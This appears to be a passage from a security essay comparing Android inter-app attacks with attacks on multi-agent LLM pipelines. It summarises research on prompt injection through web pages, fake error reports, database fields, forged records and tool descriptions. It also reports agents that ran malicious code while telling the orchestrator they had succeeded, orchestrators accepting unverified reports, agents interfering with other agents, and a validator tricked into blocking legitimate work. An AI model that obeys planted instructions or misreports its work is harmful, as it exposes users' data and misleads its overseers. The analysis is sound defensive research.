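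In a second version, the search agent is benign, and the instruction comes from a web page that it retrieves. This version is more worrying because a user can choose not to install a malicious agent, but a search agent has to read pages written by strangers. The researchers also demonstrated such attacks on standard AutoGen and on AIOS with MetaGPT, where agents send messages directly to one another. These are proofs of concept without success rates, so they show that the attacks are possible but not how often they work.

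Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any tool call or message outside $T_q$, the smallest set of actions needed for the user's query $q$. By this definition, the search agent escalates when it mentions the door, before the lock agent does anything. As with $I$, applying the definition requires knowing $T_q$ in advance, which in general nobody does. Their own defence, SEAgent, checks the path of information between agents and tools against fixed policies.

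Another of their attacks closely resembles Hardy's story. CaMeL is a defence in which one model plans the tool calls from the user's request alone, and a second model, which cannot change the plan, processes untrusted text. A homeowner asks the system to give a daughter access to the front door, and says that her ID is in a recent message. CaMeL plans to read the message and then grant access. But the attacker has added text to the message that substitutes a different ID, so the system grants access to the attacker. The system took the same sequence of actions the owner wanted, and the attacker only had to supply a name, as with Hardy's compiler.

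In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) measured how often a related attack succeeded. The user asks a multi-agent system to open a file or web page. Its content is a fake error report with the message that the file must be run before it can be read. The agent that reads the file returns this report as its result. To solve the apparent problem, the orchestrator then has the file run, typically by an agent with permission to execute code. The file contains a program that would give an outsider control of the computer.

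The team tested AutoGen with three ways of choosing the next agent, as well as Crew AI and MetaGPT. The table gives success rates for the version in which a web page leads the system to download the file. The team ran 60 trials for each combination of system and model, using two wordings of the user's request and three styles of error report. The last row gives the rate at which the systems ran malicious code when the user asked for it directly.

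| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |
| Direct request, all systems | 0% | 6% | 37% | 41% |

The paper's summary reports averages of 45–64% per system, but the table's per-model rates for AutoGen average 67–77%. The lower figures match the rates for a different version of the attack, which uses a local file.

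The systems running on GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when the user asked directly, and refused outright in 72% of those cases, but they ran it more than half the time when a web page prompted them to. Three older prompt injection templates almost never worked on these systems, so disguising the attack as an error report seems to matter a great deal. An orchestrator has to react to its subagents' error reports to be useful, and the attack exploits this.

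Some of the failures happened when an agent recognized the danger but its refusal or warning did not stop the others. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some, with a comment warning people not to execute it, and the code-running agent executed it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent wrote warnings next to the malicious code but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code.

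*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports an even simpler attack from the same period, in which one agent passed a malicious command to another agent that had terminal access. Every model tested ran the command, even with no special wording around it. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies several times, so these rates may not hold for current models.

### Why an agent is harder to repair than an app

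A developer could fix the Settings app by making its receiver accept messages only from Settings itself, and the fix would apply to every future caller. The receiver responded to a small set of messages, and its code determined what each one did. Felt and colleagues could search for such flaws systematically because an app has a finite list of entry points.

An agent's interface is any text that it might obey, so developers have no list of entry points to check. A developer who finds that the lock agent responds to a certain request can train or instruct it to refuse, but the next attacker can word the request differently, put it in an image, or present it as an error report. Surapani and colleagues make a similar comparison with Hardy's compiler, noting that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, that permissions come from a chain of people and programs, and that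 the hostile request arrives inside a document instead of as an explicit call.

The agent's tools do have fixed interfaces, though, so the problem can still be fixed, but only at the tool. A developer can make the unlocking tool require the owner to press a button, and this restriction applies whatever the lock agent has read. Frameworks may not perform such checks properly, and *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) covers confused-deputy failures in them.

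An attack can arrive in a request or in a reply. On Android, the unprivileged app usually sends a request to the privileged one. Felt and colleagues recognized that an unprivileged app could also return a malicious reply. Their proposed defence reduces an app's permissions when it receives a request from a less privileged app, but does not cover replies. They considered attacks through replies uncommon, and covering them would have stopped many apps from working. In Triedman's attack, the malicious text arrives in a reply. An orchestrator depends on replies from subagents that read untrusted material, so exempting replies, though reasonable on phones, would leave the main route of attack open.

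A privileged Android app can ask the system which permissions its caller has. The Mailer can do the same, but its caller is always the Orchestrator. The Mailer would need a record of the whole chain to learn that a stranger's email prompted the request, and ordinary messages between agents don't contain that record.

Developers may have more reason to prevent re-delegation between agents than between apps. Felt and colleagues observed that app developers had little reason to prevent it, because the harm did not fall on their own app. A company that builds all four agents in a pipeline is harmed directly, so it has a reason to act. That incentive is lost when users install agents from third parties, as in the smart home.

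### Do better-trained models refuse?

A model that learned to recognize illegitimate requests would no longer be a confused deputy. Tests of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, give this idea some support. Wang and Mannby (2026) report in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* that instructions planted in a file and addressed to automated readers failed wherever they were tried.

Kanchi found that newer models interfered with other agents far less often than older ones. In the tests, two agents of the same model competed over shared infrastructure, and each had permission to interfere with the other's work but had not been assigned to do so. When the system listed the interfering action and stated its payoff, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it in 52 of 52 episodes. In a comparable test where older models interfered about nine times in ten, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did so in none of 100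 episodes. The tests included no prompt injection, so they measure whether agents hold back when interfering would benefit them, not whether they resist an attacker. The newer models usually cited harm to the other agent as their reason for holding back, and less often the limits of their assignment, so a request that exceeds an agent's assignment but looks harmless might still get through.

Wang and Mannby found this kind of weakness. They gave the coding agents a store of files about invented events and a question with two possible answers. One or more forged records supported the wrong answer. Every forgery in the table was older than the record it supposedly corrected and lacked a reference line that all genuine records had, and a careful reader could notice both signs. In some runs the orchestrator searched the files itself, and in others it had to use a subagent. Claude Code ran Opus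 5 with the weaker Haiku 4.5 as subagent, and Codex ran GPT-5.6-sol with the weaker GPT-5.6-terra. The table gives the number of wrong answers out of 180.

| Product and forgery | Orchestrator reads | Weaker subagent reads | Equally strong subagent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries combined | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | 128 | Not tested |
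| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | 180 | Not tested |

In the first, second and fourth rows, a strong model was almost never fooled when it read the files itself, but did much worse when a weaker model read them for it. The subagents' reports help to explain this. With the combined forgeries, Opus 5 noticed the missing reference line in all 180 runs when it read the files itself. Haiku 4.5, as the subagent, mentioned the problem in only 96 of its 180 reports. Opus 5 still gave the wrong answer after 21 of those 96 reports, so the orchestrator was also partly at fault.

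The two rows for correction notices limit the paper's conclusion that a system is as safe as its weakest agent. Codex's strong model accepted the forged notice almost every time without any help from a subagent. When the researchers removed both signs of forgery from the notice, Opus 5 accepted it in 175 of 180 runs on its own. A better model notices more signs of forgery, but this only helps if the notice contains them. The test also measured wrong answers, not privileged actions. In a deputy, a wrong answer may lead directly to a privileged action, because an orchestrator that wrongly believes a customer has changed address will ask the Mailer to write to the new one.

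*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) describes the same gap in a single run with scheduling agents. The models refused direct requests to lie, but when a dishonest user stated something false as fact, the user's agent passed it on. According to the paper, a message can look benign even though its sender has no authority to make the claim, and recognizing this requires knowledge of the particular organization. For example, a course instructor's agent is allowed to announce a new deadline but a student's agent is not, even if their messages are identical.

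An orchestrator may also delegate without checking what comes back. In one OpenClaw run in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), Minimax-M3 is the orchestrator and the user wants to free disk space with an installed cleaning script. The script contains destructive commands behind an apparently safe mode. The orchestrator reads the description but not the script, and gives the whole job to a subagent that the system presents as a top model but that is actually the older Minimax-M2.5. The subagent reads the script, runs it, and reports 476 MB recovered. The orchestrator accepts the report without asking another agent to verify it.

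An attacker who can't get a harmful action approved could still cause an agent to block useful work. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) put a forged approval into a document that one agent retrieved and another, the Validator, had to assess. The forgery never led the Validator, which ran on the open model Gemma 4, to approve an unsafe task, but it made the Validator block about half of the legitimate ones. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the Validator with a routine that approved everything. Without further checks, the agent that carried out the tasks executed all the unsafe ones, so the system's protection depended on the Validator being intact.

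Surapani and colleagues accept that training reduces the number of unauthorized actions that models attempt, and recommend it as a first filter. They argue that it cannot be the only control, because a model complies with a certain probability, and nobody can verify its behaviour against every possible input. The probability matters because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

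$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$, an attacker who sends 300 emails has about a 95% chance of succeeding. Kanchi's result of no violations in 100 episodes is statistically compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3%, and a determined attacker would also change the wording after each failure. An analyst listing what the Reader can cause should therefore include sending email, no matter how often the Mailer has refused in tests. The analyst can leave out this connection only if something other than the model's judgement blocks it.

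## How can separately limited agents combine to leak data?

In the customer-service pipeline, the Orchestrator can pass a customer's file from the Records agent to the Mailer, and the Mailer can send it to a stranger, all without any agent exceeding its own permissions. When phone apps combine their permissions on purpose, researchers call it app collusion.

### What counts as collusion

Asăvoae, Blasco and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Automated Android App Collusion Detection*, define a threat as a set of actions in a required order. For stealing contacts, the order is

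$$a_{\text{read contacts}} < a_{\text{send file}}$$

A set of at least two apps colludes if the apps together execute a sequence of actions that meets two conditions:

1. The sequence contains a known threat, and every app in the set performs at least one of the threat's actions.
2. The sequence contains communication between the apps.

In one example, a contacts app has permission to read the address book but not to use the network, while a weather app has the opposite permissions. The contacts app writes the contacts to a settings file that the weather app can open, and the weather app sends them to the attacker's server. Each app's permissions suit its apparent purpose, so a user who checks the apps separately has no reason to object. The definition also covers misuse of the phone's services and theft of money, such as one app getting another to send expensive text messages.

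The definition doesn't mention what the developers intended. *Wild Android collusions* (Blasco, Chen and colleagues, 2016) separates collusion from the confused deputy by intention, since colluding apps expose data on purpose and a confused deputy exposes it through its developer's mistake. The paper adds that both leave the same traces on the phone. Harmless cooperation can also look the same, as when a maps app shares the user's location with a social media app. *Detection of App Collusion Potential Using Logic Programming* (Blasco, Chen and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for "collusion potential" and leaves a human analyst to judge motive. Potential is the more useful idea for agents, because a planted text can cause agents that weren't built to collude to act together as colluding apps do.

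### Soundcomber and the assumption it broke

By 2011, security researchers considered it dangerous for one app to have both microphone and internet access. A tool called Kirin could block the installation of any app that asked for such a combination. *Soundcomber* (Schlegel, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) showed how an attacker could get around this kind of rule.

Soundcomber poses as an app with a legitimate need for the microphone, such as a voice recorder. When the user makes a call, it records the first few minutes and compares the opening words with a list of greetings from company hotlines. If the user has called a credit card company, Soundcomber uses a stored map of that company's phone menu to find when the user gives the card number. It then extracts the digits, whether the user speaks or types them. Because it does this on the phone itself, it has to send out only 16 digits instead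 of a long recording.

Soundcomber has no internet permission, so it sends the digits through a second app. This can be a colluding app with network access or the phone's browser, which Soundcomber opens to an address on the attacker's site. The researchers demonstrated the whole process with a call to a real credit card company and a fake card number. Their defence blanks out microphone recordings of calls to numbers the user has listed. It works regardless of how many apps the attacker has, because the data never reaches Soundcomber.

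In *Analysis of the Communication between Colluding Applications on Modern Smartphones* (2012), Marforio, Ritzdorf and colleagues argued that such attacks result from a general assumption behind permission systems, that applications restricted separately can safely run together, and don't depend on a software bug or on how Android in particular works. The installation screen encouraged users to make the same assumption by asking them to approve each app on its own. The team also tested two research tools for tracking or blocking communication between apps, and both missed some of the channels. Agents may also be able to exchange information through routes that nobody designed for communication.

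### How common collusion was on phones

When Asăvoae and colleagues wrote their definition, they knew of no colluding apps outside research. The same group soon found a case while searching 50,174 apps collected between 2012 and 2016. It came from the MoPlus SDK, a software library from the Chinese company Baidu that developers had built into many apps. The library could open a web server on the phone that let outsiders learn the phone's location, add contacts and, on phones with unlocked administrator access, install apps silently.

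Each copy of the library had only the permissions of the app that contained it. To get as much access to the phone as possible, each copy calculated a priority from its app's access, giving more weight to permission to change contacts and to apps built into the system. It stored this number in a file that other apps could read. The copies then compared their numbers, and only the app with the highest one ran the server.

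Blasco and colleagues found the library in 5,056 app packages belonging to 20 apps. *Wild Android Collusions*, Muttik's summary of the same discovery, puts the number of apps at more than 1,000, including some that Baidu did not make. Read strictly, however, the case does not meet the first condition of the definition. One app carried out the attack with its own permissions, and the others only helped to select it. The apps did not combine their permissions, so even the best-known real case is not an example of what Soundcomber demonstrated.

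Blasco and colleagues concluded in 2018 that collusion between apps was not common. That is plausible, but it rests on limited searches. Their search covered two types of channel, groups of two or three apps, and three kinds of private data. Bosu, Liu and colleagues reported in *Collusive Data Leak and More* (2017) that earlier studies comparing apps in pairs had covered at most several hundred apps.

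Attackers also found it easier to use a single app that asked for both permissions, which users usually granted, than to get two colluding apps onto the same phone. In an agent pipeline, the company itself installs the agents together and connects them, so an attacker only needs to get one of them to read text the attacker has supplied. The rarity of collusion on phones is therefore weak evidence that it will be rare among agents.

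### One library in several apps

*Intra-Library Collusion* (Taylor, Beresford and Martinovic, 2017) examines how permissions can be pooled without any extra installation. App developers use ready-made libraries for advertising, statistics or social media, and Android gives each library all the permissions of the app that contains it. If several apps on a phone contain the same library, its owner can collect different data from each app and combine it. The copies don't have to communicate on the phone, because each can send its data to the owner's server.

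Let $U_i$ be the permissions that the library can use in app $i$. By pooling, the library gains

$$g = \left|\bigcup_i U_i\right| - \max_i |U_i|$$

permissions over the most it has in any single app. In the paper's example, a library has at most two permissions in any one app but four across the phone, so $g = 2$.

Taylor and colleagues analysed 14,976 apps with over a million downloads each and combined the results with lists of the apps installed on 30,444 phones. On 57.6% of the phones, at least one library could gain permissions by pooling those of the apps that contained it, and on 20.4% three or more could. In 69.2% of cases, the library gained only one permission. For apps that were also available in October 2014, the share of phones with at least one such library rose from 46.2% to 56.8% in about two and a half years, as libraries spread and used more permissions.

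These figures measure the opportunity to combine data from different apps. The researchers assumed that users had granted every permission an app listed, which overstates the gain, but their method also missed code that a library downloads later. They found that advertising libraries routinely sent out sensitive data such as location. They did not show that any company combined this data across apps, and outsiders can't observe what a company does on its server. Blasco and colleagues would not call this collusion, since they exclude communication through an outside server, but the result would be the same for the phone's owner.

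### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The programmer Simon Willison introduced the term "lethal trifecta" in June 2025 for three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an AI agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker plants an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent follows it by fetching the private data and sending it out.

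In October 2025, Meta turned a similar list into a design rule called the "Agents Rule of Two". Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task requires all three, the agent should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

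The contacts and weather apps needed only private data and a way to send it out, because their code was hostile from the start. A benign agent becomes hostile only when it reads untrusted content, so that content takes the place of the malicious developer. Otherwise, the Rule of Two resembles Kirin's ban on dangerous combinations in one app, and it has the same weakness if administrators apply it to each agent separately. The customer-service pipeline divides the properties as follows.

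| | Untrusted content | Private data | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Web pages and inbound mail | No | Possibly, since a web request can carry data |
| Records agent | Any text that customers wrote in the database | Customer records | No |
| Mailer | No | No | Email |
| Orchestrator | In the Reader's reports | In the Records agent's reports | By instructing the Mailer |

Each agent satisfies the Rule of Two when judged only by its own permissions. But a hostile instruction can travel from the Reader to the Orchestrator, which can then request a file from the Records agent and have the Mailer send it. Splitting the three properties among agents adds steps to the attack but leaves all three available to it. The Orchestrator's own permissions give it none of the properties, yet it gains all of them through its messages. An administrator applying the Rule of Two to a pipeline therefore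 has to apply it to effective capability sets. Most useful pipelines would then need supervision or a firm block on at least one connection.

### OMNI-LEAK

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on a system where no single agent had Willison's full trifecta. An orchestrator directed a SQL agent, which answered questions by querying a database, and a Notification agent, which sent emails. The database had a public table of employees' departments and a private table of their social security numbers.

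The system has working access control. When an ordinary user asks a question, the SQL agent can't open the private table or even learn that it exists. An attacker without the necessary privileges gets nothing by asking, however clever the wording. The attack therefore waits for somebody with more access:

1. The attacker puts an instruction into a department name in the public table.
2. A privileged user asks an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in.
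3. The SQL agent reads the planted text and, with this user's access, fetches the social security numbers.
4. It returns them to the orchestrator together with a request to email them to a certain address.
5. The orchestrator passes the request to the Notification agent, which sends the email.

Access control worked correctly at every step because the user was entitled to see the numbers, but it did not restrict where the data went afterwards.

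The team wrote ten attacks in four styles. Some presented the theft as a step that had to come first, some as a compliance requirement, some as part of a fixed output format, and one combined these approaches. Each attack had an explicit version, which used the name of the private table, and an implicit version for an attacker who doesn't know how the database is organized. With five user questions, three database sizes and ten repetitions, this came to

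$$10 \times 2 \times 5 \times 3 \times 10 = 3{,}000$$

runs for each of five models. A run counted as a success only if the correct numbers reached the correct address. The researchers report the expected number of user queries per successful attack, which is the number of runs divided by the number of successes, rounded up. The table gives the range over the three database sizes.

| Model in all agents | Explicit attacks | Implicit attacks |
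|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 on the smallest database, otherwise no success | No success |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No success | No success |

Hiding the database's structure helped somewhat, but three of the five models still leaked regularly. Database size made little difference. A determined attacker would do better than these averages, which include poorly worded attacks. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash on the largest database, for instance, explicit attacks in the compliance style needed only 4 queries, compared with 9 on average.

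The test also favoured the attacker because all five user questions were about departments, where the text was planted. A real attacker may have to wait for a suitable question. Naik and colleagues calculate that even one success in 500 queries could expose the data of a 100-person company within five days, if each employee makes about one query a day and has access to the private table. Users might also notice that something is wrong, since explicit attacks on the medium database reduced GPT-4.1's rate of correct answers from 98% to 63%.

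#### Strong and weak models together

The researchers then combined their most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 4, with their most vulnerable, GPT-4.1 mini. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the other agents, an attack needed 6 to 16 queries, depending on the attack version and the database. With the roles reversed, the attack never succeeded in four of six settings and needed at least 84 queries in the other two. Which model read the planted text mattered more than which model was the orchestrator. GPT-4.1 mini tended to paraphrase the malicious instruction in its report, which removed the signs that Claude Sonnet 4 might have recognized. Wang and Mannby found a similar weakness in newer products.

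#### Four sizes of system

The team ran the attacks on four arrangements to see whether adding agents makes a system safer. The table shows the expected queries for the medium database, with explicit attacks before the slash and implicit ones after it. A dash means no attack succeeded.

| Model | SQL agent alone | Orchestrator and SQL agent | With Notification agent | With report and calendar agents too |
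|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 / 25 | 4 / 10 | 4 / 7 | 4 / 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 / 250 | 8 / 46 | 17 / 34 | 18 / 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 / 30 | 3 / 41 | 17 / 20 | 20 / 42 |
| o4-mini | 84 / 250 | 59 / 500 | – / – | – / – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 / – | 9 / 450 | – / – | – / – |

Naik and colleagues conclude that a model's safety in a single-agent system doesn't predict its safety in a multi-agent one. The table supports this less clearly than it seems to, because the attacker's goal also changes between systems. The two smaller systems can't send email, so the attacker instead tries to make the SQL agent copy the private data into the public table. The two smaller systems are therefore comparable only with each other, as are the two larger ones. Adding an orchestrator to the SQL agent made implicit attacks much easier against GPT-4.1 but harder against o4-mini, and adding the report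 and calendar agents had no consistent effect.

Claude Sonnet 4's results depended on the attack's goal. It never sent the data by email, and its SQL agent often described the planted text as malicious. But when almost identical text told it to copy the data to the public table, explicit attacks succeeded in about one in ten queries. The researchers suspect that its training taught it to recognize phishing, for which a strange email address is a typical clue. If so, its perfect score in the main test reflects resistance to sending data by email. The public table is another way out because an attacker can read it later, and an analyst who counts only email would miss it. Under Meta's rule, the SQL agent's ability to change the database already counts as a third property.

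All five models date from 2025, and the exact rates probably don't hold for their successors. In Wang and Mannby's tests, newer models resisted planted instructions better than forged facts. But the route OMNI-LEAK uses doesn't depend on a particular model. It remains open as long as one agent reads outsiders' text with a privileged user's access and another can send out what the first one finds.

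### When an ordinary request is enough

The trifecta describes theft by an outsider, who needs to get untrusted content into the system. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, describes a leak that requires no such content. An employee with normal access makes one request in businesslike language, and the orchestrator splits it into subtasks that each look harmless but together break company policy.

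In one scenario, an employee asks for a continuous sync of customer account data to a cloud service so that the board can see live figures on personal devices before a meeting. The orchestrator plans three subtasks: extract the records, reformat them, and publish them with automatic updates. The plan puts customers' personal data on an external service without the approval that the policy requires. In the personnel scenarios, an agent may be allowed to retrieve each of several fields about employees, but the fields together identify individuals.

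The researchers measure how well a plan $P$ with subtasks $T_i$ evades a set of safety classifiers, which are programs that score text for signs of harm. If $f_c(T_i)$ is the score that classifier $c$ gives to a subtask, then

$$FS(P) = 1 - \max_i \max_c f_c(T_i)$$

All 14 plans in the main test got the top score of 1, which means that no classifier found anything suspicious in any subtask. With the open model gpt-oss-20b as the orchestrator, 10 of the 14 requests (71%) led to plans that violated policy. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, 5 of the 14 requests (36%) did, but that model produced a plan for only 9 of them. The researchers infer that better planners are more vulnerable, but the numbers are too small to show this. The gap also shrinks to 71% against 56% among requests that led to a plan.

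Four of the six families of classifiers flagged nothing, including the two that determine the score, though the paper's summary states that every subtask passed all six. A fifth, WildGuard, flagged 16 of 42 subtasks, and the sixth, which examined whole plans, flagged 11 of 14. Neither was much use, because both flagged harmless requests at similar rates. More importantly, the paper argues that no improvement to checks on single subtasks could close the gap. But when the researchers asked a language model to look for violations within single steps, it found some in all 14 plans, so many of the plans may have contained a visibly bad step that simple classifiers missed. The argument is stronger for the personnel data, where the harm can lie entirely in the combination.

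As a defence, Ahad and colleagues have another language model judge the whole plan before any agent starts work. Together with fixed rules about data flow, this check detected all 10 attacks and raised no false alarms on eight harmless plans. The detection rate is partly circular, because a plan counted as a successful attack only if the same judge had called it unsafe. The agents were also simulated, so no data moved. Still, many pipelines may lack a check on the whole plan. In the customer-service pipeline, an employee could ask for a list of dissatisfied customers to be sent to an outside consultant. The Records agent would see a normal query and the Mailer a normal email, and only the Orchestrator's plan would show both steps.

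### Tools that several agents share

Companies often connect several agents to the same outside service, for example through an MCP server. The service's operator then receives data from agents with different permissions, which could repeat the problem of intra-library collusion on phones. Taylor and colleagues list five conditions for that collusion, and most have a counterpart in agent pipelines.

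| Condition for a library on a phone | Server shared by several agents |
|---|---|
| Two or more apps contain the library | Two or more agents connect to the server |
| The apps together have more permissions than any one of them | The agents have different permissions |
| The library's code can use at least two of these permissions | The server can't use the agents' permissions, but receives what they send |
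| The library can identify the phone | The server can link requests by account or by content |
| The library sends data to its owner | The data arrives there with every request |

Suppose the Reader, the Records agent and the Mailer all use one translation server. It receives complaints from the Reader, customer files from the Records agent and outgoing letters from the Mailer. Its operator could combine these to learn more about a customer than any one of the agents has access to. The agents' permission lists would show only that each may request translations. As with advertising libraries, nobody outside the operator's company could see whether it combined the data.

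Libraries and servers differ on the third condition. A library on a phone can read the contacts itself whenever its app has permission, while a remote server has to wait for an agent to send it data. (A server that runs on the company's own machine may have direct access to files there, which makes it more like a library.) But a server's replies enter the agent's context. A dishonest translation server could add a request for the customer's full history to its translation, and the Records agent might comply. The data a server can obtain therefore depends on what the agents can be persuaded to send, whereas an Android library can obtain only data that its host app has permission to access.

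This also makes the risk harder to measure. Taylor and colleagues could estimate the potential for pooling from lists of installed apps and the code inside them. An administrator can list which agents connect to which servers, but a request written in prose may contain anything in the agent's context, including material from other agents.

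## How can a message or task reach the wrong recipient?

In the leaks described so far, every message went to the agent its sender intended. Suppose instead that the Orchestrator in the customer-service pipeline needs a letter translated, finds two services with almost the same description, and picks the one a stranger published last week. The stranger now has the letter, even though no agent exceeded its permissions. Android apps had this problem first, because an Android intent does not have to name its recipient.

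### How Android chooses a recipient

Android delivers an implicit Android intent to a component whose filter matches it. Chin, Felt and colleagues (2011), in *Analyzing Inter-Application Communication in Android*, give the rule for a match. If $A$, $C$ and $D$ are the actions, categories and data types listed in a message $m$ or a filter $f$, then in simplified notation $f$ matches $m$ when

$$A_m \subseteq A_f, \quad C_m \subseteq C_f \quad \text{and} \quad D_m \subseteq D_f$$

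On Android, a message matches an app's filter if the filter lists the message's action, category and data type, even if it lists others too. An image editor, for instance, can publish a filter for the action "edit" and any type of image. Android does not check who wrote the app or whether it can really edit images. A malicious app can therefore qualify for a message just by listing the same values, and an app that lists every known value will match almost any message.

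In intent hijacking, an app intercepts an Android intent that it was not meant to receive. The attack takes a different form for each type of component. In the reverse case, intent spoofing, the attacker's app sends the intent, and the recipient acts on it when it should have rejected it.

| Attack | What happens | How Android chose the recipient in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity hijacking | The attacker's screen opens instead of the intended one | The user chose, unless there was already a default |
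| Service hijacking | The sender connects to the attacker's background service | At random among the matching services |
| Broadcast theft | The attacker's receiver reads an announcement | Every matching receiver got it, for some broadcasts in order of priority |
| Intent spoofing | The attacker's app triggers a component that expected only internal or system messages | The attacker could name the component |

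The user's choice of app gives some protection against activity hijacking, but an attacker can give the fake screen a confusing name or offer a useful app, such as a browser, that the user willingly makes the default. If a donation button opens a payment screen through an implicit Android intent, a fake screen could collect the payment details. Service hijacking is harder to notice because it involves no screen. In both kinds of hijacking, the attacker can also return a false result, such as a report that a task is complete. When Android delivers a broadcast in order of priority, a high-priority receiver can change the result or stop the broadcast from reaching the remaining receivers.

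Some Android intents carry permissions as well as data. A sender can attach temporary access to private data, and a "pending" intent lets its holder act with the permissions of the app that created it. An app that intercepts such a message gains those permissions too, much like the recipient of a misdirected capability token.

Spoofing often exploits components that developers left open by accident. ICE, an app that shows paramedics a patient's medical details on a locked phone, listened for the system's announcement that the phone had started up. Registering for that announcement made ICE's receiver public, and the receiver did not check the messages it received, so any other app could send it one and make ICE exit.

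### What ComDroid found

Chin and colleagues built ComDroid, a tool that examines an Android app's manifest and compiled code. It warns about outgoing intents (messages) that an unintended app could receive and components that an unintended app could call. On 50 paid and 50 free popular apps, it produced 1,414 warnings, 1,013 about outgoing messages and 401 about components. In 97% of the apps, at least one message was vulnerable to activity hijacking, though on average only 27.7% of the messages that opened a screen were vulnerable.

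A warning shows that something is exposed, but an attack on it might do no harm. The researchers therefore manually checked all 181 warnings for 20 of the apps, chosen at random, and built test attacks where necessary.

| Verdict | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability that needs no mistake by the user | 20 |
| Vulnerability that works if the user is tricked | 14 |
| Programming error, but no vulnerability | 16 |
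| Undetermined | 25 |
| None of these | 106 |

Twelve of the 20 apps had at least one of the 34 vulnerabilities. An attacker could also have exploited 100 of the 106 cases in the last row, but only to annoy the user, for example by turning on a flashlight.

Spoofing caused fewer warnings than hijacking, and less than a third of the total, but it accounted for 15 of the 20 vulnerabilities that did not depend on tricking the user, which were the more serious ones. The 14 that did depend on tricking the user were all activity hijacks. These numbers are small, and the reviewers had neither the source code nor the developers' own account of what each component was for.

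Many of the flaws arose because apps used Android intents both internally and to communicate with other apps. Developers invented an action name for their own app and used it like an address. To receive the message, a component needed a filter, and adding one made the component public. Even developers who were careful about security made such mistakes. In a separate review of ten financial and commercial apps, Chin and colleagues found vulnerabilities in four. One app opened a bank's login page with an implicit Android intent, so a malicious app could have shown a fake page instead.

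### How Android changed

Chin and colleagues proposed that Android deliver an implicit intent inside the sender's own app whenever a component there matched, and that a filter no longer be enough to make a component public, except in certain cases. The two changes would have removed 156 of the 1,414 warnings and 7 of the 34 vulnerabilities. In *Improving the Security*'s tests on random samples of apps, the first change caused no problems, but the second broke some functions. Android's later changes mostly require developers to make these choices themselves.

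| Android version | Change | Attack it limits |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | An app can no longer bind to a service, which opens a lasting connection, with an implicit Android intent | Service hijacking |
| 12 | A component with a filter must state whether it is open to other apps, or the app cannot be installed | Spoofing |
| 14 | Implicit Android intents reach only components that are open to other apps | Hijacking of internal messages |
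| 14 | Most broadcast receivers that an app registers while running must state whether they are open to other apps | Spoofing |
| 16 | A receiving app can require explicit Android intents from other apps to match its filters | Spoofing |

Android Developers also advise against declaring any intent filter for a service. Apps built for Android 14 or later must address their private components explicitly, which Android Developers say stops malicious apps from intercepting messages meant for those components. The intent-matching rule in Android 16 is voluntary. Android Developers acknowledge that its effect may be limited at first, but they plan to make it the default.

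Android 16 also adds a default protection against intent redirection, an attack described in Android Developers' *Intent redirection*. A malicious app hides one Android intent (a message requesting an action) inside another, and the receiving app launches the inner intent with its own access. The outer intent reaches the app it names, but the attacker makes that app a confused deputy.

### How an agent chooses a tool or another agent

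Agents that choose among outside services rely on descriptions in ordinary language. With MCP, the process has five steps:

1. The operator of a server publishes each tool's name, description and parameters.
2. The program that runs the agent loads these into the model's context.
3. When a user makes a request, the model picks the tool whose description seems to fit and writes the input for it.
4. The program sends that input, with any data it contains, to the server.
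5. The server's reply enters the model's context.

Whoever writes a tool's description decides what it claims, as with an Android filter. Android compares fixed fields, and a match only makes an app eligible, but a persuasive description may lead a model to choose one tool over its competitors. ToolHijacker attacks systems that search a large library of tools. It uses a description designed both to appear in the search results and to make the model choose the attacker's tool from them. This is the closest counterpart to service hijacking, because the attacker's tool receives the task and the user may never see which tool the model picked.

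A tool's description is also text in the model's context, so it can work as a prompt injection. In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions in the description that can affect how the agent uses other tools. By contrast, a malicious Android app's filter may compete with Google Maps for a message, but it can't change what another app sends to Google Maps.

The same weaknesses apply when agents choose other agents. In the Agent2Agent protocol, an agent's operator publishes an "agent card" with the agent's name, address and skills. A stranger could publish a false card for a specialist in refund complaints, and an Orchestrator that selects agents by their cards might send that agent customers' files. The card gives the stranger no permission to read the database, but the Orchestrator supplies the data anyway. The mislabelled OpenClaw subagent in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* was a related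 case.

### Poisoned tools that the agent never calls

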